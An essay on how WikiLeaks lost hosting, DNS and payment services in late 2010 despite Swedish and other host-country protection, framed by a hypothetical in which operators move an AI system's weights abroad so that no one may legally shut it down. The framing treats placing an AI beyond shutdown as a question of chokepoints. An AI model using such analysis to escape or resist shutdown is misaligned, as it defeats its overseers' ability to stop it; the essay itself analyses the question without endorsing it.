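# WikiLeaks in 2010 and the limits of host-country protection for an AI system moved abroad

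## What happened to WikiLeaks in December 2010

WikiLeaks is a non-profit organisation that publishes confidential documents, many of them from anonymous sources. Julian Assange, an Australian, founded it in 2006. On 28 November 2010 it began to publish messages that US embassies had sent to the State Department. Within ten days, the companies that hosted its website and kept its web address working had dropped it, and PayPal, Mastercard and Visa had stopped handling donations to it. No court had ordered any of these companies to do so. The documents stayed online almost throughout, on other companies' servers and at other addresses.

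Businesses like these are intermediaries, companies that supply a service someone else needs to operate online, such as hosting, domain names or payments. Losing one is often only a nuisance, because a competitor will take the customer the same day. The loss is more serious when the service is a chokepoint, meaning that the customer needs it, few companies supply it and nobody can replace it quickly.

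### WikiLeaks before the cables

*A Free Irresponsible Press*, by the Harvard law professor Benkler (2011), gives the fullest account of the affair. Benkler criticizes both the companies and the US government, and Assange annotated a draft of the article, but its dates come from press reports of the time.

WikiLeaks registered its domain name in October 2006. That December it released its first document, a Somali rebel leader's decision to assassinate government officials. Over the next three years its targets varied in country and politics, and the United States was only one of them. It published papers on corruption in Kenya, the operating manual of the Guantanamo Bay detention camp, internal documents of the Church of Scientology, the membership list of the far-right British National Party and the emails of climate scientists. Amnesty International gave it an award in 2009 for material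 on killings and disappearances in Kenya.

In April 2010 WikiLeaks released a video, shot from a US attack helicopter, of an attack in Iraq that killed civilians, including two Reuters employees. In July it published about 77,000 military field reports from Afghanistan, and in October close to 400,000 from Iraq. The US national security adviser said the July release could endanger American lives. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, later wrote to the Senate that a review had so far found no sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised.

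The 251,287 embassy messages, or cables, came next. They were from 274 embassies, consulates and missions, and dated from 1966 to February 2010. *#cablegate*, a report on the trade site journalism.co.uk, says that 15,652 were classified "secret" and 101,748 "confidential". None was top secret. Some were diplomatically important, such as those recording Gulf states' support for an American attack on Iran, and others were gossip.

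WikiLeaks handled this release more cautiously than the earlier ones. Five publications (the *Guardian*, the *New York Times*, *Der Spiegel*, *Le Monde* and *El País*) had the whole collection in advance. Their staff chose which cables to print and blacked out names. WikiLeaks then published almost only those cables, with the same redactions.

### A home in Sweden

WikiLeaks had long chosen where to keep its servers based on host-country protection, the safety that a country's law gives to anything located or operating on its territory. According to Salon's *WikiLeaks seeks online safe haven in Sweden* (2010), an Associated Press story, WikiLeaks moved its servers from the United States to Sweden in 2007 to benefit from laws that protect whistleblowers. Assange said that material also passed through Belgium for the same reason.

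Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act, a part of the constitution whose origins go back to 1766, gives confidential sources strong protection. It forbids journalists to reveal them and, outside cases such as treason, forbids officials to look for them. But a website that does not belong to an established publisher has to apply for this protection, and WikiLeaks never had. *A Swedish Shield, Unraised* (2010), published by the US press magazine *Columbia Journalism Review*, quotes the official in charge at the Swedish licensing authority as having no application on file. A certificate cost about $200 and could take as little as a week, but it required a responsible editor resident in Sweden and editorial work done mainly from there, which would have been awkward for an organisation whose volunteers lived all over the world.

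So WikiLeaks relied on ordinary Swedish law and on Swedish restraint in applying it. A Justice Ministry official told the Associated Press that law enforcement could not close a website by injunction before a court had convicted its publishers, although police could seize a server during a criminal investigation. Oscar Swartz, the founder of the Swedish internet provider Bahnhof, thought the wording of the laws mattered less than how restrained Swedes were in using them. An earlier case gave his view some support. A Swedish prosecutor had refused Russian calls to investigate a Chechen rebel site on Swedish servers, because Swedish law existed to protect public order in Sweden.

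In August 2010 the Swedish Pirate Party, a small party that campaigns for copyright reform, agreed to host some of WikiLeaks' servers, on the theory that police would be more hesitant to raid a political party. A Lund University researcher told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (*New data haven*, 2010) that the main protection was that nobody had yet tested the legal status of a party's web hosting.

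WikiLeaks volunteers had prepared the helicopter video largely in Iceland. In June 2010 the Icelandic parliament voted unanimously for the Icelandic Modern Media Initiative, a plan for new media laws. According to Nieman Lab's *What will Iceland's new media laws mean for journalists?* (2010), these laws would make the country a safe haven for publishers worldwide and for their servers. The vote committed the government to changing the law, but the changes had not yet been made.

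Swedish media lawyers pointed out to CJR in September, three months before it mattered, that this protection had a limit. The constitution barred Swedish authorities from trying to identify a source, but it did not bar foreign governments or private companies from doing so.

### Three weeks

Readers need three technical terms to follow the events. A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a server with traffic from many machines at once so that ordinary visitors cannot reach it. Cloud hosting means renting computing power and storage from a company with very large numbers of servers, and customers can rent more or less as their traffic changes. The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as wikileaks.org into the numerical address of a server. If the translation stops, the server still works, but people cannot reach it by typing the name.

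- 28 November: WikiLeaks and its partner newspapers publish the first cables.
- 28 November: A DDoS attack knocks the main WikiLeaks site offline, and WikiLeaks shifts it to Amazon's cloud servers.
- 30 November: A second attack passes 10 gigabits a second.
- 1 December: Amazon stops hosting WikiLeaks.
- 2 December: EveryDNS, the US company that provides DNS for wikileaks.org, ends its service at 10 pm Eastern time.
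- 3 December: WikiLeaks reopens under a Swiss name, wikileaks.ch.
- 4 December: PayPal suspends the WikiLeaks account.
- 4 December: A call for mirrors, full copies of the site on other people's servers, is circulating; more than 2,000 exist by the middle of the month.
- 6 December: Mastercard announces that it will stop WikiLeaks from taking payments on its cards.
- 6 December: The Swiss postal bank closes Assange's personal account.
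- 7 December: Visa follows Mastercard.
- 17 December: Bank of America stops handling payments to WikiLeaks.

Most of these dates come from Benkler. The size of the second attack comes from WikiLeaks' own Twitter messages, which a Harvard-hosted blog collected in *Wikileaks survives multiple network attacks* (2010). The hour of the EveryDNS cut-off comes from the company's statement in DW's *WikiLeaks' online dance* (2010). Benkler places the first attack a few hours after the first cables appeared, while eWeek's *WikiLeaks No Longer on Amazon EC2, Returns to Swedish Hosting Service* places it a few hours before. Nobody has established who was responsible for that attack.

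The move to Amazon makes it harder to draw a lesson about havens. Before the attack, Bahnhof hosted the main site in Sweden. WikiLeaks left because Amazon could absorb traffic that would overwhelm smaller hosts. This gave an American company control of part of its operation, partly on American soil, just as American politicians were growing angry. Swedish law did not apply to Amazon's decision to withdraw. But WikiLeaks would have depended on EveryDNS and the payment companies wherever its servers were.

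The list leaves out some smaller losses. In the same week that Amazon acted, the Seattle company Tableau took down charts that WikiLeaks had published using its software. Later in December, Apple removed an iPhone app that a developer with no connection to WikiLeaks had built to display the cables.

### What was public, and what no court had ordered

When the first companies acted, WikiLeaks had published very little of what it held. American newspapers counted 272 public cables on 30 November, the day before Amazon's decision, or about one in every 900. *WikiWars*, a live log on the Australian technology site iTnews, counted 1,344 on 14 December and 1,532 two days later, or 0.61 percent of the collection. Benkler's description of "a few hundred" for the whole first month does not fit that tally. It is fair for the first withdrawals but too low for Bank of America's.

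Much of the American public had reason to think otherwise. Benkler examined 111 stories in major US newspapers that mentioned the number of cables. Of these, 68 stated as fact that WikiLeaks had released thousands of cables or the full quarter of a million, and another 20 could easily be read that way. Amazon's own notice referred to 250,000 documents that WikiLeaks "is publishing". WikiLeaks did eventually publish the entire set without redactions, after a security breach, as *WikiLeaks publishes all 251,000 US embassy cables* reports. People who feared a full release in December 2010 were eventually proved right, but the companies acted on a release that had not yet happened.

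None of the companies acted on a court order. Benkler found "no clear evidence" that an official with the power to compel them had directed them. In the only direct intervention that anyone acknowledged, Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, publicly called on companies to stop hosting WikiLeaks. Amazon denied that a government inquiry had prompted its decision, and the other companies gave their own reasons. The political pressure stopped short of a legal order, though how much it influenced the companies is disputed.

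One judge in France did consider the matter in those weeks. A government minister had called on internet companies not to host the cables. OVH, a French firm whose servers WikiLeaks was using, then asked a court whether hosting them was illegal. According to Netcraft, a British company that monitors websites, the judge declined to force OVH to shut the site down, and OVH let WikiLeaks stay.

### The question for an AI system

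Two people whom DW interviewed on 3 December disagreed about how much the location of servers mattered. Marcia Hoffman, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group in San Francisco, said that the United States had no leverage when servers were in other countries, and that the documents could reappear anyway wherever someone was willing to host them. Joe McNamee of European Digital Rights, a campaign group in Brussels, thought location was becoming less important because governments were working on deals with internet providers to act against sites abroad without going to court.

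Their disagreement also applies to AI models. Training a model produces its model weights, a file of numbers that a computer needs to run it. Whoever holds the file can copy it to a server in another country, much as WikiLeaks moved its documents. But running the model also requires computers that load the weights and calculate a response to each request. A large model usually needs many machines with specialised chips. Someone has to own or rent those machines, power them, connect them to the network and pay the bills, and most operators buy at least some of this from other companies.

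Suppose a country's law forbade anyone to seize an AI system or switch it off, and the system's operators moved its weights and machines there to gain that protection. Could someone still stop the system through the companies that serve it? The case is so far hypothetical for an AI system, but WikiLeaks faced the same question in practice.

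## Hosting: where the server stands and who runs it

A website, like an AI system on rented machines, depends first on its host, the company whose servers answer its visitors. Anyone who wants to stop the site can target the machine or the company, which may be in different countries. Normally only the police of the country where a machine stands can seize it, which is why WikiLeaks took such an interest in Swedish law. But the company's managers may work on another continent, under a government that can question them, embarrass them or take them to court. They can also close a customer's account for their own reasons, which can end the service in every country where the company has servers. A customer who rents a server in Ireland from an American company can therefore lose the account through a decision made in the United States, even though the machine is under Irish law.

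### The Irish server

Anyone can look up which company an internet address belongs to, and Netcraft did this for WikiLeaks several times in the autumn of 2010. When WikiLeaks published the Iraq war logs in October, it served them partly from Amazon machines in the United States. A day later, Netcraft found that the American machines were gone, leaving one server in France and an Amazon server in Ireland. According to Netcraft, the hosting of the main site changed in the same way within days.

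The most likely motive was caution about the US government, since Netcraft thought WikiLeaks had prepared for American intervention over the war logs. If so, the change gave only partial protection, because it put the machines out of reach of American police but left one of them with Amazon, a Seattle company. By the end of November WikiLeaks had given up even this precaution and was using Amazon in both countries.

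| Date (2010) | Main site | Site with the newest documents |
|---|---|---|
| October, at first | Amazon (US) | War logs: Amazon (US) among others |
| October, some days later | Amazon (Ireland), Octopuce (France) | War logs: the same two |
| 28 November, before the attack | Bahnhof (Sweden) | Cables: not yet open |
| 28–30 November | Amazon (US and Ireland) | Cables: Amazon (US), Octopuce (France) |
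| 1 December, after the removal | Bahnhof (Sweden), OVH (France) | Cables: the same two |

When Amazon ended its service on 1 December, WikiLeaks lost its Irish server as well as its American ones. Netcraft's *WikiLeaks ousted by Amazon moves to Europe* lists only Bahnhof and OVH as hosts afterwards. Nothing suggests that an Irish court or official was involved.

Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks without a government order, so its foreign servers were not the safeguard some observers had expected. The Hindu's *WikiLeaks site evades hackers with shift to Amazon* had pointed out that not all of Amazon's servers were in the United States, and that the cables themselves seemed to be hosted by Octopuce, so an order to Amazon would not remove the cables from the internet. The cables did stay online elsewhere, but the article had assumed that the danger to the Amazon servers was a government order.

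How much Amazon was hosting is still uncertain. The security firm Errata Security downloaded pages from Amazon's American address on the day before the removal. According to the firm's *Random notes on Wikileaks vs. Amazon AWS Web Service* (2010), the recorded traffic proved that Amazon was delivering index pages of the cables site. The traffic included no cables, and Amazon's server could have been sending visitors elsewhere for those. Errata Security believed that Amazon held the cables but could not prove it.

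### From the attack to the removal

The attack that led WikiLeaks to move to Amazon began at about 10:05 a.m. Eastern time on 28 November. *Cyberattack Against WikiLeaks Was Weak* (Poulsen, 2010) reports that Arbor Networks, a company that analyses hostile internet traffic, measured the attack traffic at 2 to 4 gigabits a second, slightly above the average for such attacks. The largest of the previous year had peaked at 60 to 100. The attack on WikiLeaks worked partly because the attacking machines held connections to its servers open, which kept other visitors out.

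The host's reaction probably mattered as much. According to Arbor's chief scientist, whom Prince (2010) quotes in *WikiLeaks Hit with DoS Attack Before Documents Leaked*, network engineers were saying that the Swedish host and the networks that connected it to the internet had decided to throw away all traffic for WikiLeaks rather than carry the flood. Engineers call this blackholing. It protects the host's other customers, but it also makes the target unreachable, which is what the attacker wanted. (Arbor's measurements concern Bahnhof. MIT Technology Review's *Wikileaks Switches to Amazon After Distributed Hacker Attack* says that another Swedish host, PRQ, did the blackholing.)

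WikiLeaks pointed its addresses at Amazon's data centre in Dublin and later at American servers too. The cables site was working shortly after 4 pm, six hours after the attack began, with 219 cables on it.

Until that September, WikiLeaks could return within an hour of losing a host, because a volunteer had built a system that kept the document archive separate from the public addresses. The volunteer resigned in a staff revolt, and the departing group took the software out of service but left the machines. Poulsen describes the hosting of the later releases as "itinerant". The old system would have made any single host easier to replace, though it would not have withstood a flood of traffic.

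Staff of Senator Lieberman's committee contacted Amazon on Tuesday 30 November after reading in the press that it was hosting WikiLeaks. According to CT Mirror's *Lieberman, Amazon and Wikileaks* (2010), they left questions with a press secretary, including "Are there plans to take the ..." Amazon called back on Wednesday morning to say that it had removed WikiLeaks.

Lieberman then issued a statement, which the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published as *Amazon Severs Ties with Wikileaks*. He said he wished Amazon had acted sooner, in response to WikiLeaks' earlier releases, and that its decision "should set the standard" for other companies. He called on any other company hosting WikiLeaks to drop it. PBS's *Amazon boots WikiLeaks but site lives on* quotes a further passage, in which he said that no responsible company, "whether American or foreign", should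 help distribute the material, and promised to question Amazon about the extent of its dealings with WikiLeaks.

Lieberman's public call could not have prompted Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks, as Benkler presents it, because Amazon had already acted according to the statement that contained the call. If an official influenced Amazon, it was through the committee staff's questions of the day before. The call may well have influenced companies that withdrew later. Tableau took down its WikiLeaks charts after Lieberman's public request, DW reported. A committee spokeswoman said that the staff had contacted no other technology company, but that Lieberman hoped Amazon's example would "send a message", according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

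Amazon refused to comment for more than 24 hours. Late on Thursday it published a statement saying it was "inaccurate" that a government inquiry had prompted the decision. It also denied that the DDoS attacks had been the reason, saying it had successfully defended against them. WikiLeaks replied on Twitter that it was one thing to be cowardly and another to lie about it, Agence France-Presse reported in *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010).

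The timing is the best evidence against Amazon's denial. Amazon had served WikiLeaks since October, through the whole of the Iraq release, and stopped the morning after Senate committee staff asked about it. Some press reports said Lieberman's office had asked Amazon to cut its ties, but the committee's own account includes only a question, with no such request. The week had also brought a second, larger attack and worldwide publicity. Amazon did not screen customers in advance, so its managers may have learned that WikiLeaks was one of them from the same news stories as the committee. The inquiry probably at least hastened the decision, but nobody outside Amazon has shown that it caused it. Whether such questions can amount to unlawful coercion depends on later court decisions.

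### Amazon's two reasons

Amazon said that WikiLeaks had broken two promises in Amazon's terms of service. As quoted in CRN's *Amazon*, a trade-press report, the terms required customers to promise that they "own or otherwise control all of the rights to the content" and that using the content would "not cause injury to any person or entity".

The wording of Amazon's terms supported its objection about rights, since WikiLeaks did not own the cables and had no permission to publish them. It is less clear which rights Amazon meant. Documents that US officials write as part of their job have no copyright in the United States, so Amazon presumably meant the government's authority over classified papers. On that reading, any newspaper that put a leaked classified document on an Amazon server would also break the terms. The objection applied equally to the Iraq war logs, which Amazon had served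 in October without objecting. Either nobody at Amazon had looked, or the lack of rights was not enough by itself to make the company act.

As its second reason, Amazon said it was not credible that anyone could have carefully redacted the "250,000 classified documents that WikiLeaks is publishing". James Ball, a journalist volunteering for WikiLeaks, called this statement "disingenuous" because only about 300 of the documents were public at the time. *Amazon Issues Statement on WikiLeaks* (2010) also includes Ball's point that the newspapers that redacted the published cables had discussed them in detail with the US government.

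Amazon's phrase "is publishing" was a fair description of the plan, since WikiLeaks had announced that it would release the whole collection "in stages" over the following months. A host that expects harm does not have to wait for it. But WikiLeaks was publishing far more slowly than it had planned. Plenel (2011), in *En défense d'Internet et de WikiLeaks*, counted 1,862 public cables on 21 December. At that rate the whole set would have taken nearly nine years, and redaction at that pace was credible.

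Redaction did not remove every risk. One cable, which WikiLeaks and the *Guardian* published on 8 December, showed that the Zimbabwean prime minister, Morgan Tsvangirai, privately supported sanctions against President Mugabe's regime. The regime used the cable as an excuse to look into prosecuting him for treason. This happened after Amazon's decision, so it cannot have been a reason for it, but it is the kind of injury Amazon's terms described. The *Guardian* would have broken the same promise if it had been an Amazon customer.

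The unredacted release of September 2011 confirmed Amazon's fear that names would come out, though it resulted from a security breach and not from the careful process that Amazon had doubted. The release is also weak evidence of what was on Amazon's servers in 2010. Amazon complained of customers "storing" other people's data as well as publishing it, but no evidence has emerged that the unpublished cables were there. If they were not, removing the site could not keep them secret.

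Amazon does not seem to have needed either reason to protect itself. Ryan Calo of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society thought US law would probably have shielded the company, according to the center's *Amazon Stops Hosting WikiLeaks Website*. Legal experts cited by the *Wall Street Journal* also considered legal action against it unlikely. On that view, the withdrawal was over-compliance, meaning that a company goes further than the law requires in cutting off a customer, to avoid risk.

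Hal Roberts, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Center, was more troubled by the possibility that Amazon was telling the truth and had acted purely on its own reading of its terms. Roberts (2010) argued in *Amazon's Wikileaks Takedown* that Lieberman at least answered to voters, but if Amazon acted alone, a company had settled very hard questions about ownership and harm with no legal process. Benkler similarly complains that Amazon made the same judgment an official would have to make before banning a publication, but no court could review it because no official had ordered it.

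### OVH asks a judge

Errata Security could not fetch the WikiLeaks cables site at about 11 am on Wednesday, but by 10 pm that day it was back online, running from Bahnhof and from OVH, a large host based in Roubaix in northern France.

WikiLeaks had used OVH's ordinary website to order a server with protection against attacks, paying less than 150 euros by credit card. OVH's managing director, Octave Klaba, said the company learned from the press that WikiLeaks was its customer. By Friday Éric Besson, the French industry minister, had written to the government's advisory council on industry and technology asking how to get WikiLeaks off French servers. In the letter, quoted in International Business Times' *France seeks to bar hosting WikiLeaks website*, he called the situation "not acceptable".

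OVH was now in much the same position as Amazon, with a customer it had not chosen and a politician who wanted that customer gone. It asked the courts whether the site was legal. No judge ruled either way, though the press reported the result as a victory for OVH. According to Governance Now's *French web host need not shut down WikiLeaks site* (2010), an Agence France-Presse story, a court in Lille rejected the first application as incomplete. OVH applied again on 6 December, in Lille and in Paris. Lille refused again, and the Paris court said that the case needed further argument. *Internet Enemies 2011* (Reporters Without Borders, 2011) says that a court declared itself not competent to rule and called for an open debate.

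OVH treated the lack of a prohibition as enough reason to host WikiLeaks. Klaba said that the courts, not politicians or OVH, should decide whether to close a site. He said the company was neither for nor against WikiLeaks, and added, "Now that it's with us, we will fulfil the contract."

French law gave OVH reason to be careful about both suspending WikiLeaks and continuing to host it. The justice ministry explained the law in February 2011, in a reply to a member of parliament that the Assemblée nationale published as *Question écrite n° 94206*. A host that suspends a whole site on its own initiative may be breaking its contract, and the customer can ask a court to make it resume service or pay damages. But a host can also be liable if it knows its servers hold plainly illegal material and does not act promptly. It therefore makes sense for a host to ask a judge first. Amazon, by contrast,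 had terms that let it decide for itself, and lawyers saw little legal risk for it in either choice.

It is hard to establish what happened next on OVH's servers. Benkler and Bagnoud (2010), in *Wikileaks, petit résumé de l'affaire*, both report that the French server stopped on the weekend after Besson's letter and that traffic went to Sweden, but neither gives a cause. An expulsion seems unlikely, because Klaba was still promising to honour the contract after that weekend. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, Besson later said it was up to the prime minister whether to forbid OVH to host the site. Reporters Without Borders wrote the following year only that Besson "tried" to prohibit the hosting.

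### Nationality, size or conviction

Octopuce, a small Paris company that had hosted WikiLeaks for about six weeks, stopped on the same Wednesday as Amazon. Its head, Benjamin Sontag, told DW that the latest attack had overwhelmed the company's equipment and forced it to ask WikiLeaks to find "another safe haven". Nobody has suggested that politics influenced the decision.

Bahnhof's chairman, Jon Karlung, said that the company treated WikiLeaks like any other customer, at a service level that would normally cost 500 to 1,000 euros a month. He said it would close a site only on a solid legal claim from the Swedish authorities, "not an American senator". PRQ, which was hosting WikiLeaks by Friday, sold anonymity. Its chief executive, Mikael Viborg, preferred not to know who the customers were, but WikiLeaks had told him. It had paid 11,000 dollars through an intermediary for three months'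 hosting. The Swedish Pirate Party, which took over hosting the cables when the French server stopped, did so because it agreed with WikiLeaks.

The hosts' decisions divided by nationality. The American host, Amazon, dropped WikiLeaks under political criticism, and no European host did. A government's power over its own companies doesn't easily explain this difference, because OVH kept hosting WikiLeaks while its own government pressed it openly and at ministerial level, whereas Amazon had faced only some questions from a committee's staff. But OVH's nationality did place it under a different body of law, in which dropping a customer could be a breach of contract.

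Size explains the case of Octopuce, which ran out of capacity, but it is not a general explanation, because OVH was also a big commercial host. Amazon was also unusual because almost every American household knew it as a shop. Benkler suspects that the companies that withdrew were worried about whom the public associated them with, and a company that sells servers to other businesses has less to fear from angry shoppers. This explanation seems plausible for Amazon, though no internal document supports it.

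The Pirate Party hosted WikiLeaks out of conviction, and PRQ probably did too. Conviction does not explain OVH's conduct, since OVH insisted that it had no opinion. OVH may be the most useful example for anyone hoping to stay online, because a customer cannot count on finding a host that shares its cause but might find one that thinks judges should decide whether to close a site. Half a dozen hosts and a single customer are too few to separate these explanations properly, but the comparison between OVH and Amazon suggests that the contract and the law behind it mattered more than the host's nationality.

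### What protection cost

WikiLeaks had a Swedish host that was willing to defy an American senator, but it still moved to Amazon. Roberts, who had spent a year with colleagues studying DDoS attacks on independent media and human rights sites, explains why this predicament is common. A site can protect itself against small attacks that exploit weaknesses in its software. A large attack fills the link between the host and the rest of the internet, and then it doesn't matter how well the site's own server works. The host usually takes the target down to protect the other sites on its network.

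Defending against such a flood takes enormous bandwidth, specialised skill and often personal contacts at the networks sending the traffic. Roberts thought that only a couple of dozen organisations worldwide had enough of these to fight off the biggest attacks. He estimated that an attack of 10 gigabits a second, the size WikiLeaks reported on 30 November, could take down almost any other internet provider. Arbor gave a lower figure for the first attack, modest beside the largest of the period, but an attack of that size was still enough to cause most providers serious trouble.

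Commercial protection started at thousands of dollars a month, excluding bandwidth, and rose steeply from there. Amazon's cloud appealed to organisations short of money because it charged according to use. Some large companies also offered free hosting with protection, through services such as the blogging platform Blogger. Roberts and his colleagues recommended that sites at risk either find the money or accept such a service, but had misgivings because the company could then take the site down whenever it chose. Roberts thought it would be worse to leave that decision to whoever controlled enough machines to mount an attack.

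WikiLeaks faced both dangers within four days. Its Swedish host apparently discarded traffic to the site during an attack of 2 to 4 gigabits a second. Amazon, which also hosted the site, withstood the attacks but then removed it.

WikiLeaks may have had a wider choice of hosts than Roberts feared. OVH sold it a server with attack protection for less than 150 euros, although nobody has shown that the server could have survived an attack of 10 gigabits a second. The Pirate Party's server came under heavy attack the day after it began hosting the cables, but Benkler reports no significant disruption. Hosting was therefore a weak chokepoint, because although WikiLeaks always needed a host, its documents were small enough to move in hours and it could find another company in another country to take them.

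## Domain names: how a site can be online and unreachable

By the evening of 1 December, WikiLeaks had replaced Amazon with hosts in Europe. A day later it lost its DNS provider, EveryDNS, and most people had no way to find the site, although it was still running.

### One request for wikileaks.org

In November 2010, when someone typed wikileaks.org into a browser, the computer sent the name to a name server, a machine that supplies addresses, at the user's internet provider. IEEE Spectrum's *WikiLeaks Demonstrates Web Resiliency* explains that this server usually had the address already, because providers keep copies of earlier answers and refresh them from time to time. If it had no fresh copy, it queried the name servers responsible for every name ending in .org. Those servers held only the names of four name servers at EveryDNS, which had the site's address. The provider's server then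 got the address from EveryDNS and passed it to the browser, which could then contact the web host.

*PIR and wikileaks.ORG* (Cieslak, 2010), posted to an Internet Society mailing list on 4 December, includes a trace that shows where the lookup failed. The name was still registered to WikiLeaks, and the .org servers still pointed to the four machines at EveryDNS, but those machines did not reply.

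Cieslak was answering Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, who had asked whether EveryDNS was the registrar. Many press accounts were also vague about who did what. In the same discussion, Koch (2010) distinguished the roles, three of which concern the domain name itself.

| Role | For wikileaks.org | How it can cut a site off | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry: keeps the master list of names with one ending | Public Interest Registry (US) | Removes the name from the list or points it elsewhere | Use a name with another ending |
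| Registrar: sells names and enters changes in the registry's list | Dynadot (US) | Deletes or freezes the owner's entry | Go to court, or register another name |
| DNS operator: runs the name servers that hold the site's address | EveryDNS (US) | Stops answering lookups | Enter another operator through the registrar |

In 2008 a US district court hearing a civil suit ordered WikiLeaks's registrar, Dynadot, to delete the records for wikileaks.org, though it soon reversed the order. Seizure at the registry was a more recent worry, because the US government had just taken a number of .com and .net names through their American registry, Verisign, as Leenaars (2010) pointed out in *The Internet Society on the Wikileaks issue*. No DNS operator can help an owner whose name has been seized at the registry.

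In October 2010 Netcraft warned that EveryDNS and Dynadot were possible weak points because both were American companies. EveryDNS was the one that acted, and it was the easiest of the three to replace.

### EveryDNS ends its free service

EveryDNS was a free service based in Manchester, New Hampshire. Amodio (2010), in *wikileaks dns*, copied its statement to the North American Network Operators' Group mailing list, a forum for engineers who run large networks. According to the statement, the company gave WikiLeaks 24 hours' notice by email at about 10 pm Eastern time on 1 December, and also sent notices through Twitter and the chat on WikiLeaks' website. Nobody replied, according to The Register's *Wikileaks' DNS pulls plug, citing collateral DDoS damage*, and EveryDNS stopped the service at 10 pm on 2 December.

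EveryDNS relied on a rule in its acceptable use policy: "Member shall not interfere with another Member's use and enjoyment of the Service". It said that wikileaks.org had come under several DDoS attacks, and that these and future attacks threatened machines that almost 500,000 other websites depended on. It added that any downtime was WikiLeaks' own fault for not using another provider. In a later statement quoted by Datamation, EveryDNS said it was taking no position on what the site published.

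Engineers on the list disagreed about whether this was a good reason. Randy Bush, quoted in Chase (2010), took the policy to mean that EveryDNS would drop the name of any site that came under attack. He hoped the company would treat all victims alike. He said that if it did not, he could no longer, as a registrar, accept registrations that relied on it.

Bush's complaint has a technical basis. Traffic that floods a website goes to the host's numerical address, not through the DNS operator, so an attack on Bahnhof's servers need not have harmed EveryDNS. Jack Bates, quoted by Ferguson (2010), inferred that the attackers must have hit EveryDNS's own name servers. In that case, he argued, nobody could expect the company to let its other customers lose service to protect one. He thought the 24 hours' notice showed that EveryDNS had partly coped, but that a company would not want to provide constant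 monitoring and defence on a free service. Koch's explanation of the DNS supports Bates on the mechanism, because a successful attack on a name server affects every customer it serves.

Aronius (2010) accepted that a free service might reasonably have such a limit, but thought the provider should state it plainly in its terms, because customers might choose a provider on that basis. He also wondered, half-jokingly, whether the attack had happened.

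The company's statement included no measurements that would settle his doubt. The decision may also have been political, since EveryDNS sent the notice on the same day that Senator Lieberman called on other companies to follow Amazon. But no evidence has emerged that an official approached EveryDNS, and the attacks are enough to explain its decision if they were as serious as it said.

### Making a customer too expensive to keep

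If EveryDNS's account is true, it withdrew service because of the attacks, not because of a court order or a politician's call. The attackers only had to make WikiLeaks more trouble than it was worth as a customer, without needing to defeat the company's defences. This was easier because WikiLeaks paid nothing. EveryDNS then ended the service under its own terms, possibly with no opinion about the documents.

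Host-country protection does little against a denial-of-service attack, because the attacker needs no jurisdiction over the provider. The same method had already worked in Sweden, where networks discarded WikiLeaks' traffic, and in Paris, where Octopuce ran out of capacity. These attacks are usually crimes, but that helps only if someone can find the attackers. They have been illegal in the United States since 1996, yet *Distributed Denial of Service Attacks Against Independent Media and Human Rights Sites* (Zuckerman, Roberts and colleagues, 2010) cites a survey showing that most network administrators do not bother to report them.

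Zuckerman and colleagues also surveyed the administrators of such sites in nine countries. Of those whose sites had been attacked, 55 percent said their internet provider had responded by shutting the site down, according to ITPro's *Human rights bodies under seige from DDoS strikes*. The report gives the example of the Russian newspaper *Novaya Gazeta*, whose website was once down for more than a week. Its deputy editor suspected government-sponsored youth groups but was not sure. A government that wanted a site gone would benefit from that uncertainty, because it could encourage or tolerate attackers without issuing an order that a court could review.

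Mark Jeftovic, the head of the Canadian DNS company easyDNS, sympathised with both WikiLeaks and EveryDNS. On the company's blog, he estimated that 90 percent of attacked customers are fraudsters, distributors of viruses and the like (easyDNS, 2010). A provider is happy to drop them, and the attack follows them elsewhere. Customers with every right to be online are harder cases, but he wrote that a provider sometimes has to cut off even them, if only to gain time to think.

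Jeftovic's company, EasyDNS, then took WikiLeaks on, which is the best evidence that a provider could protect its other customers without dropping the one under attack. *WikiLeaks Emerging as Hydra-Like Web Entity That's Hard to Kill* (Rashid, 2010) reports that EasyDNS confined WikiLeaks to four name servers in London, Hong Kong and on both coasts of North America. They were run by Prolexic, a company that specialised in absorbing attacks, and Jeftovic expected little effect on anyone else. A provider could therefore solve the problem EveryDNS described by paying for separate machines, though a free service had no obvious reason to spend the money.

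EasyDNS volunteered because bloggers and journalists had confused it with EveryDNS and blamed it for cutting WikiLeaks off, and because it had come under attack, as Threat Level, a blog of the magazine *Wired*, reported. Providers therefore risked attack for dropping WikiLeaks as well as for keeping it. Jeftovic felt that his company had "done the time" and might as well "do the crime". Most of the customers who commented on his post congratulated him, but a few said they were leaving.

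### A number, then a Swiss name

On the night of the cut-off, even network engineers did not have the site's numerical address. Ken Chase half-jokingly asked whether someone could wake a hibernating laptop with its network cable unplugged and read the address from its memory. DeMan (2010) records that Stéphane Bortzmeyer, who worked for the French registry, had two old addresses. One worked, but the other did not, perhaps because its server held several sites and used the domain name to select which one to deliver. Bortzmeyer found another working address on Twitter.

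WikiLeaks posted a numerical address for its site on Twitter at about 4 am Eastern time on 3 December. A link to a numerical address later became Google's top result for WikiLeaks, according to a *Wired* report quoted by Weinstein. A numerical address is a poor permanent substitute for a domain name because it belongs to the host and stops working when the site moves. The owner of a domain name can point it at a new host without visitors noticing.

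Shortly after posting the number, WikiLeaks announced that it had moved to wikileaks.ch. The Swiss Pirate Party had registered the name about six months earlier and had pointed it at WikiLeaks ever since. The party's president explained in an email (Simonet 2010, *Pirate Party Switzerland and wikileaks.ch (summary)*) that WikiLeaks had not told the party it was about to make the name official, and that the party found out when a journalist called.

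Netcraft's *WikiLeaks moves domain to Switzerland* found that the Swiss name led to a machine in Sweden, which held no documents and redirected visitors to OVH in France. The name's DNS operator was still EveryDNS, which had just dropped WikiLeaks. The move had replaced the American registry and registrar, neither of which had acted against WikiLeaks. Netcraft's *WikiLeaks.ch goes down as EveryDNS pulls the plug again* reports that EveryDNS disabled the Swiss name the same day. The most likely explanation is that nobody had checked the settings since the party registered the name.

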